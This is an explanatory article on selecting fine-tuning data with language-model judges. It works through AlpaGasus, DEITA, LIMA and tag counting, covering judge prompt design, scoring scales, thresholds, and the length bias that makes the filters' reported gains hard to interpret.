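# Scoring instruction data with language-model judges to filter fine-tuning sets

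## What it means to filter fine-tuning data with a model judge

To filter fine-tuning data with a model judge, a developer has a strong language model score each example in a large collection of instructions and answers, then trains a model on only the few thousand with the best scores. Researchers took up the method in 2023, when machine-written training data had become cheap and plentiful and much of it was clearly wrong. Scoring costs money, while picking the same number of examples at random, or picking those with the longest answers, costs almost nothing. A fair test therefore compares the filter with these cheaper methods as well as with the unfiltered collection.

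### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model comes out of its first stage of training, pretraining, able to continue text: given some words, it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Give it a question and it may answer, or it may carry on with three more questions. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Each example is a pair, made of an instruction (sometimes with an input to work on) and a response. The recipe in *Self-Instruct* (2022), an early method for generating such pairs, is the usual one: join the instruction and the input into a single prompt, then train the model to produce the response. For a prompt *i* and a response made of tokens r₁, r₂, …, training lowers the quantity

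loss(i, r) = − Σₜ log p(rₜ | i, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

which means that the model comes to give that response a higher probability after that prompt.

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reprints some instruction-response pairs from Alpaca, the best-known machine-written collection. In one, the instruction is to translate "Bonne chance" into English, and the response is "Good luck." In another, the instruction is to sort an item as animal or vegetable, the item is "Banana," and the response is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." In a third, the instruction is to create a company logo, and the response is only a placeholder for missing output.

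The formula above has no term for whether a response is right. Training on the banana pair raises the probability of the banana answer by the same rule that raises the probability of "Good luck." A developer who wants the model to learn from only one of them has to remove the other before training starts.

### Where the large, noisy pools came from

The pool is the full set of pairs available for selection. Alpaca's holds 52,002, almost all written by a language model. The technique behind it starts with a list of 175 tasks that the *Self-Instruct* researchers and their labmates wrote by hand. At each step, it draws eight instructions from the list, six human-written and two machine-written, and shows them to a language model as examples for writing new ones. A new instruction is added only if its word overlap with every existing one is below a set limit. The model then writes inputs and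 responses for the new instructions.

This method produced about 52,000 instructions with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. One of the researchers checked 200 of them, along with one worked example for each. Of the instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable. Every part of the instruction and its example was valid in 54% of cases.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) simplified the pipeline and ran it with a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generating the whole dataset for less than $500. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, the smallest of Meta's new pretrained models, for three hours on eight GPUs. Five of the researchers compared its answers blind with those of text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and the graders had helped build the model, but it was enough to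 show that a noisy dataset could still produce a usable assistant, and many groups copied the approach.

The 54% figure describes the GPT-3 data, not Alpaca. The best human evidence on Alpaca's noise comes from *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), in which 17 professional language experts examined about 6,000 of the pairs and found deficiencies in 46.8%. Their nine criteria ranged from safety and factual correctness to warmth and richness of detail, so a terse but correct answer could count as deficient. The 46.8% is therefore not an error rate, and the share of pairs that are wrong in the way the banana pair is wrong must be lower.

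The same project shows why people wanted to automate the reading. The work on those 6,000 pairs took 129 person-days, and at that pace the full pool would take more than 1,100.

### LIMA and the case for small sets

A filter that discards most of a pool makes sense only if a small set can be enough, and *Self-Instruct* gave early hints that it can. It trained GPT-3 on growing portions of its own data, and the gains almost leveled off after 16,000 instructions. Keeping the instructions but having a better model rewrite the responses improved the result by 10%.

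In May 2023, the influential *LIMA* experiment (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 instruction-response pairs. The researchers wanted varied instructions with responses in one consistent style. They took 400 pairs from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing research dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. For the Stack Exchange pairs, the question had to make sense from its title alone and the top answer needed a score of at least 10 from the site's users. They also dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person.

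Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against a version of text-davinci-003. LIMA also tended to beat a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that the team fine-tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca pairs.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to answer in. If that is right, a thousand examples might well be enough. One of their side results fits this idea. With no conversations in its training set, LIMA lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test dialogues. After the team added 30 conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to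 76.1%.

LIMA showed that a small set of pairs chosen by people can work, but not that Alpaca contains a good small subset or that a language model could find one. LIMA's pairs were never a subset of a noisy pool, and the comparison with Alpaca changed the number of pairs, their source, who wrote the responses and how long they were, all at once. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later found that LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as even the 1,000 longest in Alpaca.

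The team's smaller experiments test filtering more directly. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on either 2,000 filtered or 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange pairs, then had ChatGPT grade the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Models trained on the filtered pairs scored half a point higher. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data brought no visible gain. But the filters removed short answers as well as unpopular ones, so the half-point difference can't be attributed entirely to better content.

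Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the mental effort of building such a set is hard to scale. Filtering with a model judge is an attempt to get the same benefit without that effort.

### The selection problem

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, write the task down formally. Let X = {x₁, …, xₙ} be the pool, where each x is a pair, and let m be the budget, the number of pairs to keep. Let Q(S) be the performance of the model after fine-tuning on a subset S. The aim is to find

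S* = argmax Q(S), over all S ⊂ X with |S| = m

(They state it over selection strategies, since in practice a developer chooses a rule and the rule produces the subset.)

Nobody can solve this directly. The number of ways to take 1,000 pairs from Alpaca's 52,002 has more than 2,100 digits, and finding Q for any one of them means a training run and an evaluation. Even a modest version of the question is out of reach. The value of adding one pair x to a set S is

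v(x | S) = Q(S ∪ {x}) − Q(S)

Measuring the effect of adding each remaining pair to one fixed set of 1,000 would take 51,002 more training runs, and each effect would probably be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs.

A score from a language model, called the judge, replaces v, the training value of a pair. The judge can score a pair by reading it, without a training run. It may give a quality score, for how good the response is, or a complexity score, for how demanding the instruction is. The developer hopes that pairs with high scores also have high training value.

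A pair's score may not reflect v even when the judge makes no mistakes. One reason is that v depends on what else is in the set S, while the score depends only on the pair. If the pool contains two copies of an excellent pair, both get the top score, though the second adds very little. A model's existing knowledge also matters. "Good luck" is a perfect translation, but a model that already knows French may learn almost nothing from it.

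LIMA compared a model trained on 2,000 wikiHow pairs with one trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange pairs. Zhou and colleagues considered the responses in both sets excellent, but every wikiHow instruction is a "how to" question, and the model trained on the more varied Stack Exchange set did significantly better. They acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. They also report that as few as six examples could determine whether their model managed to write text with a complex structure. A judge that reads one pair at a time can't tell that the set needs those six examples.

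### The judge and the evaluator

After training, a second grader, the evaluator, grades the fine-tuned model's answers and so supplies the Q in the formulas above. It can be a person, a computer program or another language model. It is separate from the judge, which scores the training data. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Chen and colleagues, for instance, call the model that scores training pairs an "auto-grader" and the model that compares the finished systems a "judge."

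The distinction between the judge that filters the data and the evaluator that tests the fine-tuned model matters most when both are language models, perhaps from the same company. Suppose both give longer answers higher scores. The judge selects long responses, the fine-tuned model learns to write at length, and the evaluator scores it higher for doing so. The developer then records a gain that a human reader might not notice.

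Model judges are popular because they mostly agree with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts matched each other. But a judge that agrees with people on average can still be consistently biased in one direction, and a filter that uses its scores can select for that bias.

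Two of the common tests for fine-tuned models use a model as evaluator:

- **MT-Bench** puts the system through short conversations on subjects such as writing, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4 scores the replies out of 10.
- **AlpacaEval** has a language model compare the system's answer to each instruction with a baseline model's answer. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons the system wins.

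A system can raise its plain win rate just by writing more, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the evaluator's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length difference set to zero. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on votes by human users, from 0.93 to 0.98. Length can still affect the corrected win rate, though. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the same model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when the researchers changed only the length they asked it for.

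The other three tests have a fixed rule or an answer key:

- **IFEval** gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a keyword that must appear.
- **MMLU** is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions across 57 subjects. It mostly measures knowledge, which on Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis comes from pretraining anyway.
- **LLMBar** tests the graders. Each item has an instruction and two responses, one of which follows it better according to a label that people settled in advance. A developer can use it to try out a judge or an evaluator, but not the fine-tuned model.

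### The job, step by step

1. Gather the pool and fix the budget.
2. Choose a judge, and decide whether it should score the response, the instruction or both.
3. Score the pool. With direct rating, the judge sees one pair at a time, as in AlpaGasus. With comparative scoring, it sees several versions of an example together; DEITA, the method of Liu and colleagues, does this on a small sample and then trains a cheaper model, a trained scorer, to predict the scores for the rest.
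4. Turn the scores into a training set. The simplest rule takes the highest scores, and a diversity filter can skip any pair too similar to one already in the set.
5. Check a sample of the scores against human readers before spending anything on training.
6. Choose the evaluators, and include at least one test that does not share the judge's preferences.
7. Fine-tune on the selected set. With the same settings, fine-tune a random control on the same number of pairs drawn at random, and a longest-response control on the same number of pairs with the longest responses. Evaluate all three.
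8. Examine the selected pairs for whatever the judge favours, such as length, a certain tone or some subjects over others.
9. Repeat the comparison on a larger pool or a different dataset if the filter is meant for more than one.
10. Set the gain over the two controls against the cost of the scoring.

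## Rating each pair with one prompt

AlpaGasus is the simplest example of direct rating. Chen and colleagues sent each of Alpaca's 52,002 pairs to ChatGPT with the same short prompt asking for a score. They had to decide what to rate, what scale to use, whether to request an explanation before or after the score, and what minimum score a pair needed to be kept. They give little reason for most of these choices, and later research on model judges suggests making some of them differently.

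### The prompt and the cut

ChatGPT receives the instruction, any input and the response, which the prompt attributes to an "AI assistant". It must rate the response's "accuracy" from 0 to 5, putting the score alone on the first line and an explanation on the next. A developer can replace "accuracy" with another word without changing the rest of the template.

Write G(x, p) for the score that the judge G gives to pair x under prompt p, and τ for the threshold. The training set is then

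S = {x ∈ X : G(x, p) ≥ τ}

With τ = 4.5, this leaves 9,229 pairs, or 17.75% of the pool. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took 14 minutes instead of 80.

ChatGPT gave "Good luck" a 5.0 and both the banana answer and the missing logo a 2.0, so the filter does catch some obvious failures, but most of the pairs it removes are not so clearly bad. ChatGPT scored in half-point steps, and a threshold of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 pairs, so roughly 30,000 pairs, well over half the pool, must have scored exactly 4.0. Most of the selection therefore depends on how ChatGPT distinguishes a 4.5 from a 4.0.

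### What "accuracy" measures

Chen and colleagues chose accuracy because they thought it close to what people expect from a model's answers. Their published examples suggest that ChatGPT applied this criterion loosely. It gave 4.0 to a comparison of commercial and investment banks that it called mostly accurate, citing missing examples and too little on regulation. It also gave 4.0 to a list of seven crops grown in California, as the instruction required, because California grows other crops too. A list of soft drinks that included milkshakes twice got 4.5. These few examples show that a correct answer can be filtered out for lack of detail, but not how often this happens, because the researchers picked them.

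A developer could ask the judge to rate a different quality. Chen and colleagues replaced "accuracy" with "helpfulness" in the prompt and trained a model on only about 2,000 pairs. It beat a model trained on random pairs on all four of their test sets, and beat one trained on the full data on three. They don't compare the helpfulness set directly with the accuracy set.

Asking the judge to rate several qualities in one prompt would take fewer calls, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that the order in which a prompt lists its criteria changes the scores. This is a reason to ask about one quality per prompt, as AlpaGasus does.

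The prompt's bigger weakness is probably that it never explains what a 2 or a 4 means. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score answers to open-ended tasks from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with human ones. In the condition closest to AlpaGasus, GPT-4o scored answers without reasoning first and without scoring criteria or a reference answer (a good answer to compare against), and the correlation with the human scores was 0.422. Adding the criteria raised it to 0.641. Describing only the top and bottom scores worked about as well as describing all five, so the extra text can be short.

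The gain would probably be smaller in a filter, because the criteria in that experiment were specific to each task, while a filter needs one set of criteria for translations, poems and tax questions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent reasoning models and found that longer prompts with examples helped the models rate the toxicity of sentences, but made almost no difference for sentiment. The human raters also agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment. If people disagree about what makes a good response, that is a reason to spell out the criteria.

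### The scale

When Chen and colleagues tried Claude-2, an Anthropic model, as the judge, it scored in whole points, which left even fewer levels to choose between. They suggested a wider scale but left that to future work.

That work has produced mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when two raters give the same numbers, not just the same order. Agreement between the models' average and the humans' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The overall result seems to support AlpaGasus, but on the 25 items from MT-Bench, the ones most like instruction data, the 0–10 scale did best, at 0.570 against 0.517 for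 0–5. With so few items, that difference could easily be noise.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly better results from the finer scales they tried. After they converted all ratings to a 1–7 scale, the average error per item was 0.44 points for judges using 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 for judges using 1–7 or −3 to 3. Their judges rated single sentences, which is easier than rating a response to an instruction.

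Both experiments show that a threshold can't be carried over from one scale to another, though neither settles which scale is best for a filter. On MT-Bench, the same model's 0–5 and 0–10 scores agreed at only 0.726 on average, even after rescaling, so a cut at 4.5 out of 5 is not equivalent to a cut at 9 out of 10.

A finer scale may not get rid of ties either. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score two responses to the same prompt separately and counted how often the scores were equal. GPT-4o gave equal scores 17% of the time on a 9-point scale and 20% of the time on a 99-point scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the rate fell from 35% to 24%.

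It helped more to use the judge's uncertainty. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and the usual procedure keeps only the most likely one. Wang and colleagues took the weighted average instead:

mean score = Σₖ k · p(k)

If a judge puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, averaging the scores by probability gives 4.4, while the usual procedure of taking the most likely score gives 4. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two responses were tied on the 9-point scale, the averages agreed with the human preference 72% of the time, so the probabilities contained information that the single score left out.

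A developer who can't see the probabilities can instead ask for the score several times and average the answers. Yamauchi and colleagues got a correlation of 0.666 with human scores by averaging five samples from GPT-4o, against 0.635 for its single most likely output. Either method might have let a developer rank AlpaGasus's 30,000 tied pairs. But these experiments measured agreement with people and didn't train a model on the pairs that the better scores would select.

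### Score first or reasons first

A language model generates text in order, so an explanation that comes after the score can't change it. In one Alpaca pair, the instruction is to design a poster and the response is "No output required." ChatGPT rated this pair 2.5, then explained that 2.5 is the average of a completely inaccurate response and a completely accurate one. This reasoning probably wouldn't have produced the score if it had come first.

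In early experiments, judges generally did better when they gave their reasons before the score. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), this order did better on 85% of the measures, and judges that scored first sometimes gave reasons that didn't match their scores. The order can also shift scores overall. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4's average rating for a set of dialogues was 5.34 with reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, under otherwise similar instructions. A developer who changes the order therefore has to choose the threshold again.

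Newer results are less one-sided. When Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o both criteria and a reference answer, reasoning before scoring barely changed the correlation (0.666 with it, 0.664 without). When they gave it neither, reasoning first raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. AlpaGasus's prompt has neither, so reasoning first would probably have helped.

Wang and colleagues found that the judge did better without reasoning first in 30 of 40 comparisons where they scored responses by the probability-weighted average of the judge's possible scores. Once a judge has written out an argument, it puts nearly all its probability on one score, so the average adds little information beyond that score.

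In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), weaker models became much less consistent on hard comparisons when they had to answer without an explanation, while a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or improved slightly. Many current models also reason internally before writing a visible answer. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff reduced this reasoning from medium to low, their judges were no less accurate at marking answers right or wrong, but those judges had the correct answer to refer to, which a filter's judge does not.

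Asking for only a score also costs less. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a judge agreed better with people when it gave the score before explaining it, and leaving out the explanation cut its output from about 150 tokens to 10. Over a pool the size of Alpaca's, that would save about 7 million tokens. AlpaGasus had ChatGPT give the score first and then explain it, so it paid for reasoning that couldn't affect the score. The explanations are still useful to anyone checking the scores afterwards.

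The evidence favors giving a strong judge clear criteria, asking it for only a score, and averaging the scores from several samples. Asking for reasons before the score is safer when the judge is small or the prompt is vague.

### The threshold

Chen and colleagues chose the cutoff of 4.5 from the distribution of scores, so it is meaningful only for ChatGPT with this prompt and this pool. The same cutoff kept about 20% of Dolly, a collection of 15,000 pairs written by people at the software company Databricks, and 26% of a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4.

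Other judges would need different thresholds, because models differ in which scores they give most often. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o tends towards 4 on a 1–5 scale, and that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses it rated. A developer who used DeepSeek-V3 with AlpaGasus's threshold might keep half the pool.

They also tested how much a score depends on the prompt's layout. They listed the score descriptions in a different order, or replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals, and left everything else the same. Depending on the layout and the dataset, between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores changed, and up to 46% did for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Yet GPT-4o's correlation with human scores hardly changed. On the largest dataset, it was 0.567 with the ordinary layout and between 0.563 and 0.595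 with the others.

So two layouts can be equally good on average and still select different pairs. With 30,000 pairs just below the cut, a change of layout that raised only 5% of them by half a point would add 1,500 pairs to a training set of about 9,000. Xu and colleagues also found that the order of the score descriptions affects the result, and they report that averaging over a few random orders removes much of the error for most models.

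A developer can avoid some of this by fixing the budget instead of the threshold and taking the highest-scoring pairs until the budget is full. It then doesn't matter whether the judge is generous or strict overall. But ties still matter. With half-point scores and a budget of 20,000, AlpaGasus would have had to pick more than 10,000 pairs from those rated 4.0, with no difference in score to separate them.

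### What the filtered models could do

In the main tests, GPT-4 compared two models' answers to 730 instructions from four existing test sets: Vicuna (80), Koala (180), WizardLM (218) and Self-Instruct (252). It was given both answers together and scored each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Because model evaluators tend to favour an answer for its position, Chen and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. A model won overall if it scored higher in both orders, or higher in one and the same in the other. One win and one loss counted as a tie.

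The filtered model beat the full-data model on all four test sets, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also won with a different evaluation prompt and with LLaMA-2 as the starting model. On the WizardLM set, it was at least as good on 22 of the 29 skills and worse on the other seven, including coding. The judge and the evaluator were both OpenAI models, which may have favored the filtered model.

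These comparisons vary the number of training updates as well as the quality of the data. Both models went through their training sets the same number of times, so the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full pool had about 1,219 updates and the filtered one about 216. The random control removes that difference, and GPT-4 preferred the filtered model to the random one at both sizes. This is the best evidence in the paper that ChatGPT's scores were useful, though DEITA's developers found that direct rating did worse than random selection.

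Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of data in two experiments. In the first, they set the threshold at 4.0, which kept 39,000 pairs. The model trained on these pairs beat the full-data model on Koala and WizardLM but not on Vicuna or Self-Instruct, and it did worse than the model trained on 9,000. In the second, they trained on random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 pairs from the selected 9,000. The full 9,000 did best on all four test sets, and about 6,000 were enough to match the original Alpaca. Because the samples were random, the experiment doesn't show whether pairs that scored 5.0 are better than pairs that scored 4.5.

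The method also worked outside its original setting, with weaker results in places:

- **Claude-2 as judge.** About 8,000 selected pairs beat the full pool on three of the four test sets, and beat 8,000 random pairs.
- **GPT-4's responses.** The 13,721 selected pairs gave a better model than the full set on Vicuna and WizardLM, and roughly equal results overall.
- **Dolly.** The 2,996 selected pairs gave a better model than all 15,000, according to GPT-4.

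Three people then compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, 40 from each test set, and a majority vote settled each one. The filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Chen and colleagues summarise their GPT-4 comparisons with a "winning score", which can be worked out for the human study too:

(wins − losses)/N + 1 = (63 − 33)/160 + 1 ≈ 1.19

A score of 1 means the two models won equally often, and 2 would mean the filtered model won every time. If the models were equal, a split at least as lopsided as 63 to 33 would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. That is decent evidence of a real difference, but people compared the filtered model only with the full-data model, not with the random control, so the human study can't show that ChatGPT's scores caused the improvement.

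The benchmarks do include the random control. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HumanEval tests code writing.

| Benchmark | Model size | Filtered model's score | Lead over random control | Lead over full-data model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 7B | 33.76 | +1.87 | +0.75 |
| BBH | 13B | 38.92 | +0.32 | +0.25 |
| DROP | 7B | 26.03 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| DROP | 13B | 34.40 | +1.00 | +0.56 |
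| HumanEval | 7B | 12.20 | +0.61 | +0.51 |
| HumanEval | 13B | 15.86 | +0.62 | +0.12 |
| MMLU | 7B | 38.78 | +1.85 | −2.08 |
| MMLU | 13B | 46.12 | +1.14 | −1.77 |

The filtered models beat the random ones on all four tests at both sizes. This is encouraging, but half of the eight gaps are under one point. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its gap amounts to one extra problem solved at each size. Chen and colleagues give one figure per model and don't indicate how much the figures would vary if they repeated the training.

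The clearest differences are on MMLU, where training on the pairs ChatGPT chose worked better than training on a random subset but worse than training on the full pool. The smaller model scored 40.86 with the full pool, 38.78 with 9,000 pairs chosen by ChatGPT, and 36.93 with 9,000 random pairs.

The Dolly benchmarks are another reason for caution. At 13 billion parameters, the filtered model beat both the random and the full-data models on all four tests. But on DROP, the model trained on 3,000 random pairs also beat the one trained on all 15,000, by 31.61 to 26.94. ChatGPT's scores did not contribute to that 4.67-point gap, which is larger than any of the filter's gains over random pairs on Alpaca.

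## Scoring by comparison and training a cheaper scorer

A judge that rates pairs one at a time gives most of them nearly the same score, as the ties in AlpaGasus show. When Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rate four answers to the same question, ranging from one sentence to a long paragraph, it gave each one 4.5 out of 5. Scores like these are little help to a developer trying to pick the best 6,000 pairs out of 300,000.

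DEITA uses comparative scoring instead, because small differences are easier to spot side by side. ChatGPT scores only a small sample this way, and a cheaper trained model scores the rest.

### From 2,000 pairs to a trained scorer

The complexity scorer takes five steps:

1. Draw 2,000 pairs at random from Alpaca.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction to make it harder, then rewrite the result, five times in all. Each prompt asks for one kind of change: an extra constraint, a deeper question, a specific concept in place of a general one, or a task that needs several steps of reasoning. A rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words. The prompts come from Evol-Instruct, the technique behind a dataset called WizardLM.
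3. Show ChatGPT all six versions in one prompt and have it rank and score them for difficulty and complexity. Scores run from 1 to 5, with a 6 for a question too complex for ChatGPT to answer.
4. Fine-tune LLaMA 7B to predict the score from the instruction.
5. Run this model over the whole pool.

Write I₀ for the original instruction, I₁ to I₅ for the rewrites, J for the judge and f for the trained scorer. Then

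(c₀, …, c₅) = J(I₀, …, I₅)

f(Iⱼ) ≈ cⱼ

J compares six instructions, and this comparison shapes the scores that f learns from, but f itself reads only one instruction. The team's published code on Hugging Face combines the values f assigns to each of the digits 1 to 6 into one number instead of taking a single digit, so ties should be rare.

The quality scorer works the same way, except that ChatGPT rewrites the response. Each rewrite makes the response more helpful, more relevant, deeper, more creative or more detailed. ChatGPT then ranks and scores the six versions, giving a 6 to a response it couldn't improve. A second LLaMA 7B learns to predict this score from the instruction and response together. Training each scorer takes 10,000 rewrites and 2,000 comparisons from ChatGPT, regardless of the pool's size.

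### A birthday wish gets harder

Liu and colleagues print four versions of an instruction that begins as "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals."

| What the instruction asks for | Words | Direct rating (1–10) | Comparative score (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday wish for someone who loves animals | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| A heartfelt message for someone who loves one kind of animal, such as cats or birds, that mentions this love | 46 | 8 | 2 |
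| Nearly the same message, requested in grander words ("felines," "avians") | 52 | 7 | 4 |
| The same again, with personal memories or details about the animal | 76 | 8 | 6 |

Direct rating doesn't work here, since it gives the plain birthday wish 8 out of 10 and a longer version less. Comparative scoring separates the four versions, but probably not by difficulty. The third version asks for almost exactly what the second does, yet its score is twice as high. Some of what f learns to score as complexity is probably just ornate wording, though we can't tell how much from a single printed example.

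The quality examples raise a similar doubt. One instruction is to name a book about a political movement. The first response gives a title in a 28-word sentence and scores 2. The last has more than 120 words, most of them praise for the book, and scores 5. The rewriting also dropped the first half of the title.

None of the five rewriting prompts includes an instruction to make the response more accurate, although accuracy is among the criteria in the scoring prompt. The quality scorer is therefore trained on many comparisons between a less detailed answer and a more detailed one. Its training data pairs a wrong answer with a right one only if ChatGPT happens to fix or introduce a mistake while rewriting. This procedure does nothing to make the scorer especially good at catching the banana answer. Because every rewrite may add words, length and score also tend to rise together in the training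 data.

### The scorers tested alone

Before combining the scores with a diversity filter in the full method, Liu and colleagues tested each one separately. They took the 6,000 pairs with the highest scores, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, and had GPT-4 grade the result on MT-Bench. They did this with two pools:

- **The richer pool** has about 300,000 examples from WizardLM, ShareGPT (conversations that users had with ChatGPT and other chatbots) and UltraChat (machine-written conversations).
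- **The poorer pool** has 100,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, the crowdsourced conversations of OpenAssistant, and FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks recast as instructions.

Having ChatGPT rate every pair directly was too expensive, so it rated a random 50,000 from each pool. The team also ran the trained scorers on 50,000 pairs to make the comparison fair.

| How the 6,000 pairs were chosen | Pairs scored | Richer pool | Poorer pool |
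|---|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Complexity, direct rating | 50,000 | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Complexity, trained scorer | 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Complexity, trained scorer | all | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Complexity, number of tags | all | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Instruction length | all | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Quality, direct rating | 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Quality, trained scorer | 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
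| Quality, trained scorer | all | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Response length | all | 5.94 | 5.65 |

Both trained scorers beat random selection by 0.35 to 0.74 points when choosing from either of the two full pools. They also beat direct rating in all four like-for-like comparisons on 50,000 pairs.

The complexity comparison is a cleaner test of DEITA's main idea than the quality comparison, because ChatGPT judges difficulty and complexity under both prompts. The trained scorer leads by 0.57 and 0.42 on complexity. For quality, the direct-rating prompt covers only accuracy, as in AlpaGasus, while the comparative prompt also covers depth, creativity and detail. These broader criteria could explain most of the 0.85 lead on the poorer pool.

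In the 50,000-pair rows, the trained scorers did no better than random selection on the richer pool (5.73 and 5.85, against 5.84). They beat it only when they could score all 300,000 pairs. Selecting 6,000 pairs keeps 12% of the smaller set but only 2% of the full pool. So on good data, much of DEITA's advantage seems to come from having a scorer cheap enough to run on the whole pool, which allows much stricter selection. On the poorer pool, both scorers beat random selection by 0.36 even with 50,000 pairs.

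Direct rating did worse than random selection in all four cases. Ties alone wouldn't explain this, since breaking them arbitrarily should give a nearly random subset. ChatGPT's accuracy scores may favor short answers because they contain less that could be wrong. But that is a guess, and it doesn't explain why direct rating for complexity also failed.

Liu and colleagues give one score per method, so it's hard to tell which of the smaller gaps are real. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade one model on MT-Bench three times and got 6.49, 6.46 and 6.38. That variation comes from grading alone, and repeating the training would add more. The scorers' gains over random selection on the full pools look too large to be explained by this variation, but a gap of 0.1 may be noise.

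### Nearly the same result from response length

On the poorer pool, the random baseline scored 4.93, choosing the longest responses scored 5.65, and the quality scorer scored 5.67. A developer with this pool and budget could have gotten nearly all of the gain without a judge.

The quality scorer may still measure more than length, because two rules can pick different pairs and produce models with the same average score. On the richer pool, selecting by length gained 0.10 and selecting by the scorer gained 0.35, perhaps because most of the responses there were already long. The result also doesn't prove that training on longer responses makes a model more useful. Such a model writes longer answers, and GPT-4 may score them higher just for their length. A better test would have the scorer choose among responses of similar length. If it still beat random selection, it would have to be measuring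 something besides length.

The length rule also gives a model more text to learn from, because 6,000 long responses contain far more text than 6,000 random ones. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, removed this advantage. They ranked examples from FLAN and a similar dataset by four simple measures, cut each ranking into thirds with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on each third. The best measure was response length divided by prompt length. The third with the highest ratios consistently produced models that predicted held-out responses better.

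This fits DEITA's results for instructions. Choosing the longest instructions from the poorer pool gave a score of 4.00, almost a point below random selection. A long prompt followed by a one-letter answer has many tokens, but very few that the model learns to produce. Choosing responses that the base model predicted poorly gave an even lower score, 1.89, and Liu and colleagues found that those responses were mostly very short.

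Necula and colleagues trained each model once, and the grades a language model gave the answers overlapped too much to separate the thirds clearly. Their experiment makes it more plausible that response length carries real information about training value, but they tested no judge scores, so the experiment can't show how much a judge adds to that information.

### Counting tags instead

Lu and colleagues have ChatGPT list the intentions behind an instruction as short tags, then use the number of tags as the complexity score instead of asking ChatGPT for one. "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy" gets three tags: food recommendation, quantity and health.

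ChatGPT was not limited to a fixed list of tags, and it produced more than 100,000, many of them duplicates like "information request" and "request for information." The team dropped the rare ones and merged the rest, which left about 6,600. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on more than 770,000 tagged instructions to do the tagging cheaply. This model is also a trained scorer, but it learns to produce tags, and the score is a count of those tags.

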